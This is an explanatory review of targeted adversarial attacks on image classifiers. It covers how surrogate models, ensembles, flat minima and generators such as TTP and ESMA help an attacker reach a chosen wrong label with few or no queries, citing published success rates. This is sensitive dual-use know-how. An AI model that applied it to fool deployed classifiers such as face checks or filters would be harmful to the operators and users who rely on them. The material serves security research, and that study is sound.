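# Using surrogate models to locate the target class before and during a targeted adversarial attack

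## What is a targeted attack, and what information does it need in advance?

A targeted adversarial attack is a small change to an image that makes an image classifier give it a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, altered a photograph of a school bus until a classifier labelled it "sunflower". The wrong label is the target class, and the classifier under attack is the attacked model (often called the target model or the victim in papers).

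Companies seldom publish the inner workings of the classifiers they deploy, so much of the research concerns attackers who cannot inspect the model they are attacking. These attackers can instead study a surrogate model, a classifier they can inspect fully, in the hope that it has similar boundaries between classes. It is an open question how much an attacker can learn about the target class from a surrogate.

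### Scores, regions and distances

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes, has 150,528 at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Each image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier computes one score per class for each image, and the class with the highest score is the top label.

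All the points that share a top label form the decision region of that class. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes and the two highest scores are equal. The attacker starts from an image inside the region of its true class and looks for a nearby point across the boundary. That point is an adversarial example, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as a sample that stays similar to the original under some distance measure but changes the model's prediction.

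Distortion is the size of the change to the image. Hard-label studies mostly measure it by its Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. Other studies cap the largest change to any single number (the ℓ∞ measure). Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, count an attack on an ImageNet classifier as successful once the ℓ2 distortion falls below √(0.001·d), where d is how many numbers make up the image. At 224 × 224 pixels that limit is about 12.3, or a typical change of 3% of the full brightness range in each number.

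A targeted attack succeeds only when the top label of the altered image, ŷ, is the target class t, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds when ŷ is any label other than the true label y. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack.

### What the attacker can see, and what a query costs

How an attacker searches for that region depends on what information it can get from the attacked model. With full access, it can compute the gradient, the direction in which a score rises fastest, and follow it. Without full access, it must either send images to the model (each one is a query) and use the outputs, or work without any outputs from the model.

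| Access | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | Architecture, parameters and exact gradients | A published model on the attacker's own machine |
| Scores ("score-based") | Scores for all classes or for the top few | An online service that returns confidence values |
| Top label only ("hard-label" or "decision-based") | One label per query | A face check that answers "match" or "no match" |
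| None | No answer before the final image goes in | A filter that the attacker has no way to query |

The last three rows are all "black-box" attacks. NIST also recognises "gray-box" cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

More feedback does not necessarily make an attack better. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, adapted a strong score-based method to the case where the attacker sees the top label and its confidence score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted method mostly did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score. The two methods differ in more than their feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the score, but existing attacks evidently make poor use of it.

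An attacker at the bottom of the table must rely on a transfer-only attack, built entirely on surrogates. Such attacks are weak when the attacker wants a particular label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which one targeted method succeeded on 100% of images on the surrogate, a ResNet-50, but on 0.9% when the same images went to a vision transformer (ViT), a classifier of a different design.

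Queries get around this problem, but Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion as drawbacks. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks, and Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still describe the number of queries needed as a major obstacle to practical use. NIST also reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure does not apply to targeted hard-label attacks on ImageNet classifiers, for which Liu and colleagues allowed up to about 100,000 queries in their comparisons, against about 10,000 for untargeted attacks.

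### Why one class is harder to reach than any class

Part of the difference is geometric. If we move away from the original image in a straight line, the label first becomes wrong at the nearest of the 999 wrong classes along that line. A targeted attack therefore never needs less distortion than an untargeted one on the same image, and it usually needs more. The line may also never reach the target class.

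A second difficulty is that the attacker cannot tell whether it is getting closer to the target class. An attacker who sees scores can watch the target class rise from 900th place. Under hard-label access, the label changes only when the image crosses a boundary, so a hundred identical answers give the attacker no information about which direction to move.

Liu and colleagues' qFool method shows how much this changes an attack. In the untargeted version, the attacker adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, then approaches the boundary by binary search, which tests a midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. The attacker then tries many small random changes around that boundary point and records whether each one moves the image out of its true class. Averaging the changes, each with a plus or minus sign according to the result, approximates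 the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Because the boundary is nearly flat near adversarial examples, the attacker can return to the original image, move in that direction and expect to meet the boundary much closer to the original. Four rounds or fewer were enough for all 250 test images.

Neither step works in a targeted attack. Liu and colleagues found it almost impossible to reach a specific label with random noise, so they start with an arbitrary image of the target class and move it towards the original until it is about to lose the label. That boundary point can be too far from the original for them to treat the boundary as flat, so the attack has to move along it in short steps and re-estimate the direction at each one.

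Ma and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted versions of Sign-OPT, an established hard-label method that uses no surrogate, against a ViT on 1,000 ImageNet images. After 1,000 queries, mean distortion was similar, at 51.1 for the untargeted attack and 55.9 for the targeted one. It fell to 8.6 and 23.8 after 5,000 queries, and to 4.6 and 13.9 after 10,000. Even after 20,000 queries, the targeted attack had only reached 8.3. So on this model, the targeted attack's disadvantage came much more from a slower fall in distortion than from a higher starting point. This is probably because an untargeted attack can switch to whichever wrong class is nearer, whereas a targeted attack has to keep to its target class.

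### Four kinds of prior

An attacker who must limit queries to the attacked model has good reason to learn as much as possible from other sources. A prior is information about the target class or the decision boundary that the attack gets from a surrogate or from data and uses before querying the attacked model. There are four kinds of priors, each providing different information.

The most general kind of advance information is knowledge of what the target class looks like, which an attacker can have without a surrogate. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes the attacker holds one or more reference images that the attacked model already assigns to the target class, and uses neither a surrogate nor any locally trained model of the decision boundary. The reference images can be arbitrarily far from the original. The attacker can learn from them what belongs in the class, but not how little of it the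 original image would need to take on.

Hard-label attacks usually require a starting image, as Suya and colleagues note. This is the first image in the attack that the attacked model puts in the target class. Any reference image can serve, but this prior gives the attack a point to start from, whereas ten reference images describe the class. Ma and colleagues take the starting image from the target class in the training set and use the same one for every method when attacking a given class. Their targeted results therefore compare how the methods perform after the start and don't show how much a better starting image would help.

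The third kind of information is a direction in which to change the image. The straight line from the original image to the starting image provides a rough one. A surrogate can provide others, because the attacker can compute its gradients. Even a poor direction helps, since a random one is almost useless in a space this large. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. In d dimensions, the average squared cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for an ImageNet image at 224 × 224 pixels. A surrogate's gradient could match the true gradient poorly and still have a cosine many times larger than these.

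The last kind of information is the distance along a given direction at which the target class begins. Papers write this ray distance as g(θ), where θ is the direction. Measuring it on the attacked model takes many queries, because each measurement needs its own binary search, and ten queries narrow the interval only about a thousandfold. The same search on a surrogate uses no queries to the attacked model, but it finds the surrogate's boundary rather than the attacked model's. Direction and distance also depend on each other. Ma and colleagues compute the surrogate's gradient at the point where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary, so they need the distance before they can get the direction.

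The method of Xu and colleagues uses momentum, extrapolating from its earlier steps to estimate where the search is heading. Momentum steers the attack but is not a prior, because those steps rest on answers that the attacker has already used queries to get from the attacked model.

### Measured once, or at every step

An attacker needs to collect some priors only once, before the first query. These include the reference images, the starting image and the initial direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that earlier work focused on the search and overlooked this initial stage. It proposes an initial direction that requires no queries and proves that it matches the signs of the true gradient better than a random one does.

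The benefit of a prior used only once can fade, however. In untargeted attacks on the ViT, Ma and colleagues started their method, Prior-OPT, from either the best of 100 random directions or a direction found by a standard white-box attack on a surrogate. After 1,000 queries, the mean distortion was 29.1 with the surrogate start and 42.8 with the random start. After 10,000 queries, it was 5.0 and 5.2. This would be expected if the starting direction describes the boundary in one place and the attack then moves elsewhere. The surrogate start works only for untargeted attacks, so there are no matching figures for targeted ones.

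At every step, Prior-OPT therefore measures the distance to each surrogate's boundary along the current direction and computes the gradient there. It then queries the attacked model to decide how much weight to give each of these gradients and each of a set of random directions, and adjusts the current direction accordingly. The measurements on the surrogates take computing time but no queries. Only the image from the target class stays fixed, because the attacker chooses it once at the start.

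This repetition causes trouble in targeted attacks. At first, the line from the original image runs to a real member of the target class, so any surrogate that labels that member correctly has its own target region on the line. After a few steps, the direction has shifted to suit the attacked model, and the new line may miss the surrogate's target region. There is then no distance to measure on the surrogate and no gradient to compute. An untargeted attack is much less prone to this problem, because any wrong label on the surrogate will do.

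The problem got its name only recently. Suya and colleagues, who sorted 164 black-box attacks published up to 2023, list ready-made surrogates as a way to save queries only for attacks where the attacker sees all the scores. Ma and colleagues cite hard-label attacks that used surrogates as early as 2019, but object that those methods set the weight of the prior by trial and error. In their own ICLR 2025 paper, they cover the targeted case in an appendix under the heading "Acquisition of transfer-based priors in targeted attacks". They pick a substitute class on the surrogate whenever the line fails to reach the real target class.

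## Do different models place the target class in the same direction?

A surrogate helps an attacker only if its boundaries near the original image resemble those of the attacked model. Few researchers have measured this directly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that almost all recent work on boundary geometry covers one model at a time. Most of the evidence comes from transfer tests, in which researchers alter an image until a surrogate mislabels it and then check which label other models give it.

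### Early transfer tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), a different team from the designers of qFool, describe *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* as the first study to test whether targeted examples keep their target label on other models. They used five ImageNet classifiers: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images that all five models labelled correctly, they chose by hand a target class unrelated in meaning to the correct one. They then used one model's gradients to alter the image until that model gave it the target label, and tested the altered image on the other four.

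The model used to make each targeted image always gave it the target label, but other models did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. Untargeted images with similar distortion, which only have to leave the true class, fooled the other models in 61% to 95% of cases. When the typical change to each pixel value rose from about 23 to about 31 (on a scale of 0 to 255), other models still gave the target label to only 0% to 5% of the targeted images.

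The team then attacked four models at once and tested the images on the fifth. This ensemble attack raises the weighted average Σ wᵢ·pᵢ(t), where pᵢ(t) is the probability that model i gives to the target class t and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The held-out model gave the target label to 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The typical distortion was about 30, so the single-model result at a distortion of 31 largely rules out distortion as the explanation for the higher rates. The ensemble included two other ResNets whenever the held-out model was a ResNet, which may be why the ResNets had the highest rates.

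A smaller test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, supported the same conclusion. Clarifai's labels were close in meaning to the target class for 18% of the images made on the ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai uses its own list of labels.

To see why ensembles helped, Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted each model's target region for one photograph. They used a flat slice through image space, running from the original image towards an adversarial image made on four of the models. The target regions of those four overlapped closely. The held-out model, ResNet-101, also had a target region there, much smaller but with almost the same centre. All five models therefore placed the target class in the same direction for this image, and the held-out model differed mainly in the size of its region. An image near the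 edge of the four models' shared region would have fallen outside ResNet-101's smaller region. This evidence comes from a single image, and the researchers chose the slice to pass through an adversarial example that already worked on four models.

### Order, distance and orientation

"The same direction" can mean several things. Along a ray (a straight line out from the original image), two models may differ in the order of the classes they assign, the distance at which the label changes, and the orientation of the boundary where the ray crosses it, given by the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A surrogate that is wrong about one of these can still be useful for another.

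The order of classes matches across models only close to the original image. Liu, Chen and colleagues followed VGG-16's gradient away from a photograph of an anemone fish, and the first wrong label on all three ResNets was "orange". Further out, the labels differed even among the ResNets. They also tested untargeted adversarial images made on VGG-16. When an image fooled both models in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. With 999 wrong labels available, chance would give about 0.1%. Every model gave some labels often, such as "jigsaw puzzle", but that accounts for only a few percentage points of the agreement.

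The ray may also miss the target class. In the slices the team plotted around the anemone fish image, each model predicted only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 labels. This helps explain why targeted attacks that took a single step along the gradient reached the target class on only about 1% of images, even on the model that supplied the gradient.

Models agree better on the distance to the boundary, at least for leaving the true class. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on DREBIN (malware detection). From each test example they moved in a straight line towards the nearest example of another class, towards an adversarial example, or towards a random input that the model put in another class. They recorded where each model's label first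 changed. For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the example to the boundary. For instance, logistic regression's boundary lay about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The main exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps.

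Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between two networks' decision boundaries in adversarial directions. It averaged 0.32 for two ordinary networks and 0.63 when the second had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead the model. The first network's boundary was 1.64 from the original image, so even with this defence, the image only had to move moderately further to cross both boundaries.

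All these distances are untargeted, because the researchers stopped at the first change of label, whatever the new label was. They also come from small models and simple data. On ImageNet, a ray may cross the boundary of the true class more than once, so there may be no single distance to measure. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an image that repeatedly left and re-entered the true class on ResNet-152 as they moved it along VGG-16's gradient. They therefore searched such lines in small steps, because a binary search could have landed on any of the crossings.

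### Why the orientation can still be useful

Different models' gradients align only slightly, but more than random directions typically do. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of each pair of models on the same images and found average cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets and 0.01 to 0.02 for the other pairs. They describe the gradients as almost orthogonal, but these cosines are around 4 to 15 times the 0.0026 typical of a random direction at this image size.

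It may seem odd that boundaries line up in a plot while gradients are nearly perpendicular. A plot shows only two dimensions, however, and a result proved by Tramèr and colleagues shows how much room the others leave. In d dimensions, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of at least c with a given gradient is

k = min(⌊1/c²⌋, d).

For c = 0.04, k is 625, so hundreds of directions at right angles to one another can all lead towards the same boundary. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a direction with cosine c is 1/c times the distance along the gradient, or 25 times when c is 0.04. The transfer results roughly fit this. Untargeted changes of about 1.2 to 1.6 per number always fooled the surrogate but fooled other models at most 16% of the time, whereas changes of about 23 usually fooled both.

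Tramèr and colleagues used the result to look for several such directions at once, again with untargeted attacks. On two fully connected MNIST networks, with changes of length 5 or less, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network in 89% of cases. With convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are far more common in image classification, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about 2 of these also fooled the second network, although random mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time.

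Orientation can also survive a disagreement about the order of classes. The boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal, so the direction perpendicular to it is the difference between the gradients of the two scores. Suppose that the attacked model's label changes from the true class y straight to the target class t, while the surrogate's label changes from y to some other class s. Writing f for the attacked model's scores and h for the surrogate's, the two perpendiculars are

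∇f_t − ∇f_y and ∇h_s − ∇h_y.

The gradient of the true class appears in both perpendiculars. As an idealised case, suppose that all the gradients have the same length, that gradients of different classes are orthogonal, and that the two models' gradients for the same class have cosine c. The cosine between the two perpendiculars is then c/2, whereas it would be c if the surrogate's label had also changed to t. In this example, the wrong class on the surrogate halves the agreement, and the remaining half is about how to leave the true class.

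Real classes don't fit this simple case. If s resembles t, as one dog breed resembles another, their gradients probably overlap and the surrogate loses less. If the features that raise s lower t, the surrogate loses more, and its direction could even lead away from the target class. So Prior-OPT can still get a usable gradient from a substitute class, but the choice of that class is likely to matter.

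### Where the agreement comes from

Part of the agreement between separately trained models comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then shifted every image by a fixed distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, towards the opposite class. They computed this direction from the data alone. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 51% for a quadratic one, and from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network. It fell least for a convolutional network, from almost 100% to 76%. With only two classes, an untargeted attack is also a targeted one, so this is a rare early case of several models placing a chosen class in a common direction.

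The same team also built a case in which the directions differ between models. On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use that pattern, but a quadratic model can classify the digits perfectly from it. Both models remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for either one no longer worked on the other. A surrogate can therefore give the wrong direction because it relies on different features, even if it is as accurate as the attacked model and was trained on the same images.

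### Which surrogates transfer best

Attacks transfer more often between models with similar architectures. In the 2016 tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the target class rarely became the top label on another model, but it reached the top five for 5% to 11% of targeted images when both models were ResNets, and for 1% to 5% otherwise. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% of images, but it fooled a ViT on only 7.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the attacked model's architecture cannot choose a matching surrogate, but can improve the odds of a match by using several different ones.

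In the benchmark's untargeted tests, images made on a ResNet-50 alone with a standard momentum-based method fooled the ViT 14.5% of the time and Swin, another transformer, 28.1% of the time. Images made on four convolutional networks together raised these rates to 32.2% and 65.3%, even though none of the four was a transformer. Another approach needs fewer resources because it makes many variants of one network by randomly switching off parts of it, but it fooled the ViT only 18.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity among the variants.

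Another way to improve transfer is to look for a flat minimum, an altered image whose attack loss stays low when the image changes slightly in any direction. Such an image is more likely to fool the attacked model even if that model's boundary is slightly displaced from the surrogate's. The held-out ResNet-101 in the 2016 plot shows why this could work for targeted attacks, since its target region was smaller than the surrogates' but had nearly the same centre. In the benchmark, an untargeted method that seeks flat minima fooled the ViT on 68.4% of images with only a ResNet-50 as surrogate, more than twice the rate of the four-network ensemble that didn't seek them.

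Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theoretical reason to combine flatness with diversity. They treat surrogates as a training sample and ask how well an adversarial image generalises to models outside it. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, which fails when, for example, the surrogate is a ResNet and the attacked model is a ViT. Their bound therefore has an extra term. Roughly, it limits the expected loss of the attack on unseen models to the sum of

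- its average loss on the surrogates,
- a penalty for sharpness, which is small at a flat minimum,
- a penalty for the difference between the surrogates and the unseen models.

The attacker cannot calculate the last penalty, because it depends on models that the attacker cannot inspect. Instead, the attacker tries to keep it small by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses. For each surrogate, the resulting attack finds the small change that would do most to undo the attack, and adjusts the image to withstand it. Zheng and colleagues tested this method in untargeted and targeted settings. They report that it had higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks, and that flatness and diversity each contributed.

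All these rates depend on the attack method as well as the surrogate. In 2016, VGG-16 gave the target label to 1% of the images made on a ResNet-50. In the 2026 benchmark, the rate for the same two architectures was 80.5% with a method called L2T, which averages gradients over many transformed copies of the image and learns which transformations to use. L2T also worked under a tighter limit, since it could change no pixel value by more than 16. The images and other details differ, but a gap this large suggests that ResNet-50 held much more transferable information about the target class than the 2016 method extracted. Against the ViT, L2T reached 41.5%, compared with 0.9% for another targeted method.

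In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) found that a standard targeted attack made using a VGG-19 succeeded on 95.7% of images against that model but on only 0.2% to 0.3% against four other networks. They concluded that class boundaries differ too much between models to guide a targeted attack, and proposed matching the overall distribution of the target class instead. The L2T result suggests that a good part of the poor transfer came from overfitting, in which the attack exploits details of one surrogate that other models don't share.

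### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training is mainly a defence, but it also changes how useful a model is as a surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and also obtained standard versions. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and attacked eight larger ones, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They made untargeted examples from 2,000 ImageNet images, changing no pixel value by more than 16, and measured how many the attacked models still labelled correctly, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

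| Surrogate's training | Accuracy of standard attacked models | Accuracy of adversarially trained attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both groups, by 6 percentage points against standard models and 35 against adversarially trained ones. The two columns are harder to compare with each other, because adversarially trained models from these eight families labelled only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. The attack therefore caused only part of their low accuracy.

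A surrogate with standard training could still transfer well if its architecture was similar to the target's. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between standard models from the same family, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, or a small and a larger ViT. They attribute the general advantage of adversarial training to the features that each model uses. In their example, an adversarially trained network recognized an ostrich mainly by its head, body and legs, whereas a standard network depended more on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different models are more likely to share the features of a whole object, so an attack on those features transfers more widely. The ostrich example only illustrates this explanation, which they did not test separately.

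The shape of the boundary may also matter. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared distances to the boundary in many directions and found that they varied less in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. If this generally holds, the distance along one ray on an adversarially trained surrogate would better predict the distances along neighbouring rays, which would suit an attack that keeps changing direction.

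Neither result involved a target class. Features of whole objects might help even more in a targeted attack, because the altered image has to gain the features of one particular class, not just lose those of its own. But the 2016 tests showed that untargeted success can predict targeted success poorly, so the advantage in the table may not be the same size in a targeted attack.

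## What can surrogates and data reveal about the target class without any queries?

Researchers disagree about what an attacker who cannot make queries should learn in advance. The older approach uses the surrogate's decision boundary, altering the image until the surrogate gives it the target label. Naseer and colleagues favour learning what images of the target class have in common.

### Following the surrogate's boundary

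The plain version of the boundary approach starts at the original image and takes a series of small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's probability for the target class, p_t, and moves every number in the image by a fixed amount in the direction that raises p_t:

x_{k+1} = x_k + (ε/T) · sign(∇ log p_t(x_k)).

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value and T is the number of steps, so the image always stays within the permitted range. All the targeted results below use ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

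The formula for the gradient suggests two reasons why this attack so rarely works on other models. If z_j is the surrogate's score for class j, then

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ q_j ∇z_j),

where the sum runs over the other classes and q_j is the share of the remaining probability that goes to class j. The factor 1 − p_t falls towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident, even if the image would not yet convince another model. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, name vanishing gradients as one reason why iterative attacks transfer poorly. The sum also ties the direction to the classes that compete with the target on this surrogate, and another model may have different competitors.

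Later iterative attacks keep the same approach but rely less on these details. Some add momentum or compute gradients on randomly resized and shifted copies of the image. Logit, a 2021 method, maximises the raw score z_t, which removes the shrinking factor and the competing classes from the gradient.

### Matching the target class as a whole

The alternative proposed by Naseer and colleagues in 2021 is called TTP, for transferable targeted perturbations. It trains a generator, a network that takes in any image and outputs an altered version. The attacker needs a surrogate, a stock of images to alter (50,000 in their tests) and a set of images from the target class (1,300). Training repeats three steps:

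1. The generator alters a batch of images. A slight blur removes fine noise, and clipping keeps every change within the limit.
2. The surrogate, whose parameters stay fixed, processes the altered images and a batch of real images from the target class.
3. A loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the two batches, and the generator's parameters change to reduce it.

The main loss is KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where P is the outputs on altered images and Q is the outputs on real ones. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another, and adding both directions makes the comparison symmetric. A second term applies the same comparison to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, so that the generator learns patterns that survive such changes. A third term compares how similar the images within each batch are to one another.

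TTP still depends to some extent on how the surrogate distinguishes the classes. With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, it compares the probabilities assigned to the 1,000 classes. A boundary attack pushes the target's probability towards 1, whereas TTP aims to reproduce the whole pattern of probabilities that real members of the class receive. For example, the surrogate might also assign a little probability to other vehicles when shown a real fire engine. TTP can also use a surrogate trained without labels, and with one it transferred better than two earlier generators that depended on surrogates trained with labels.

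The best-known result is an average transfer rate of 32.63% from VGG-19 to a Wide ResNet over ten target classes. The same experiments included a ResNet-50 surrogate and several earlier attacks.

| Attack on the Wide ResNet | What it learns from | From VGG-19 | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, the plain iterative attack | One image and the surrogate's boundary | 0.25% | 1.89% |
| Po-TRIP, the best iterative attack tested | One image and the surrogate's boundary | 2.01% | 15.10% |
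| CDA, a generator | Many images and the surrogate's boundary | 8.35% | 69.27% |
| TTP, a generator | Many images and the target class's outputs | 32.63% | 78.25% |

CDA is a generator but still relies on the surrogate's boundary, so it helps separate the effect of using a generator from the effect of no longer relying on the boundary. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, most of the improvement came with the move from CDA to TTP. With ResNet-50, most of it came with the move from single-image attacks to a generator, and TTP added only 9 points. The case against relying on boundaries is therefore strongest when the surrogate is a poor match. Otherwise, much of the overfitting seems to come from fitting one image at a time, and training on thousands of images reduces it regardless of the loss.

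### Labels and features

A classifier's last layer scores the possible labels, while its middle layers respond to features such as textures and parts of objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) that neither is enough on its own, because label scores keep too much information about the original class, and middle-layer features, though more consistent across models, are not specific enough to produce the target label.

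The TTAA method keeps TTP's comparison of outputs and adds a second network, the feature discriminator. This network is trained to distinguish the surrogate's middle-layer features for real target-class images from those for altered images, while the generator is trained to make the two indistinguishable. During training, TTAA also deletes random squares from each perturbation, which spreads the evidence for the target class across the image.

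In attacks transferred from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, TTAA succeeded on 95.13% of images and TTP on 41.24%, averaged over three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog). When the images to be altered were paintings, TTAA fell to 39.12% on this pair of models, below TTP's 42.54%. TTAA still led on the other 17 pairs in the paintings test, usually by a modest margin, so the features seem to help. But the 95% result evidently depended on altering photographs of the same kind as those DenseNet-121 had learned from.

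### Which members of the class to imitate

TTP treats all images of the target class alike. Gao, Qi and colleagues argue in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023) that an attacker should aim for regions where the class's training images are densely packed, because separately trained models agree most there. In a small demonstration, they drew 200 points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions in the plane and trained three different networks on them. The networks gave similar outputs where the points were dense, but their outputs diverged where the points were sparse.

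They also prove a version of this claim. Take a ball of radius r around a training image of the target class, and let ρ be the number of training images of that class inside it, divided by its volume. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average outputs of two models inside the ball differ by at most the order of

√(K · d^(d/2) / (ρ · 2^d · r^d)) + γ,

where K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions and γ is the difference between the models' average outputs on the training images in the ball. Higher density makes the first term smaller.

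The bound is too loose to tell us much about real images in absolute terms. Its first term grows so quickly with d that, even for small CIFAR-10 images, it far exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency weakens in high dimensions, but maintain that it is still stronger in dense regions than in sparse ones. The bound also assumes that γ is small, meaning that the models already agree on the training images.

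Measuring density directly is impractical in thousands of dimensions, because even neighbouring images lie far apart. Gao and colleagues instead look for "easy" images, on which a surrogate has a low loss and a small loss gradient. Training uses small random batches, so images from dense regions appear more often and the model learns those regions first. If training stops early, a low loss is therefore a sign of high density. A small gradient suggests that the loss is also low for similar images nearby.

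A test on CIFAR-10 compared this idea with the boundary approach. The researchers ran three iterative attacks between pairs of models, aiming either for the target label (the boundary approach), for the surrogate's outputs on random target-class images, or for its outputs on easy ones. Using easy images worked better than using random ones by 1 to 3 percentage points in nearly every case. It improved on the ordinary label loss by less than 1 point every time, and sometimes by only 0.02.

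Easy images helped a generator more. The team's ESMA method trains one generator for all target classes and moves the surrogate's features for each altered image towards those of an easy image. ESMA transferred better than TTP between every pair of models tested, but it is less clear that density explains the improvement. The researchers measured target-class density around 450 images before and after the attack, and the number of images in the upper half of the density range rose only from 268 to 283.

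A single image of the target class can also guide the attack. Li and colleagues give their generator two inputs, the image to alter and a guiding image. The guiding image controls how strongly the generator scales and shifts its internal features, so the perturbation can draw on details of that image. One part of the loss pulls the surrogate's scores for the altered image towards those for the guiding image and away from those for the original. Another part does the same with middle-layer features.

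With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same three target classes as TTAA, this method averaged 61.5% over ten models, including the surrogate, while TTP averaged 42.6%. On the three transformers among them, this method averaged 21.0% and TTP 5.8%. This method's ten-model average was 42.1% with only the feature part of the loss and 16.5% with only the score part. Features therefore carried more of the transferable information, but the attack still needed the scores to reach the right label reliably.

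The choice of guiding image made a noticeable difference for the one class tested, the great grey owl. Randomly chosen images averaged 57.2%, while two images the researchers picked by hand as typical of the class reached 62.6% and 65.1%. The researchers also picked images with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. The best and worst matches to the class name both gave about 51%, so a closer match did not make an image a better guide.

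### Comparing the two approaches

Generators did better in early comparisons partly because the competing attacks were weak. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same ten target classes. The table shows some of their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | On DenseNet-121 | On Inception-v4 | On a ViT | Average over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative with momentum, 20 steps | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
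| Logit, 300 steps | 77.2% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| TTP | 73.7% | 25.3% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| ESMA | 83.9% | 39.3% | 21.3% | 51.8% |

Logit slightly outperformed TTP on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152. It differs from the 20-step attack in both loss and number of steps, so the table can't show which one explains the gap in their results. The table does show that a surrogate's boundary contains a lot of usable information about the target class. Logit fell far behind on the ViT, where copying the look of the class worked better, although even ESMA failed on almost four images in five.

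L2T, which follows a surrogate's boundary, also used a ResNet-50 surrogate and reached 41.5% on a ViT in the 2026 benchmark. This result weakens the case that only generators can transfer to transformers. The benchmark used different images, so we can't use its figure to rank L2T against ESMA. Averaging gradients over transformed copies of one image may help L2T much as training on many images helps a generator.

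Comparing results across papers is risky, even for the same method. For TTP from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, Naseer and colleagues report 45.8%, the TTAA paper reports 41.2%, and the ESMA paper reports 34.4%. The three studies used different target classes or training images.

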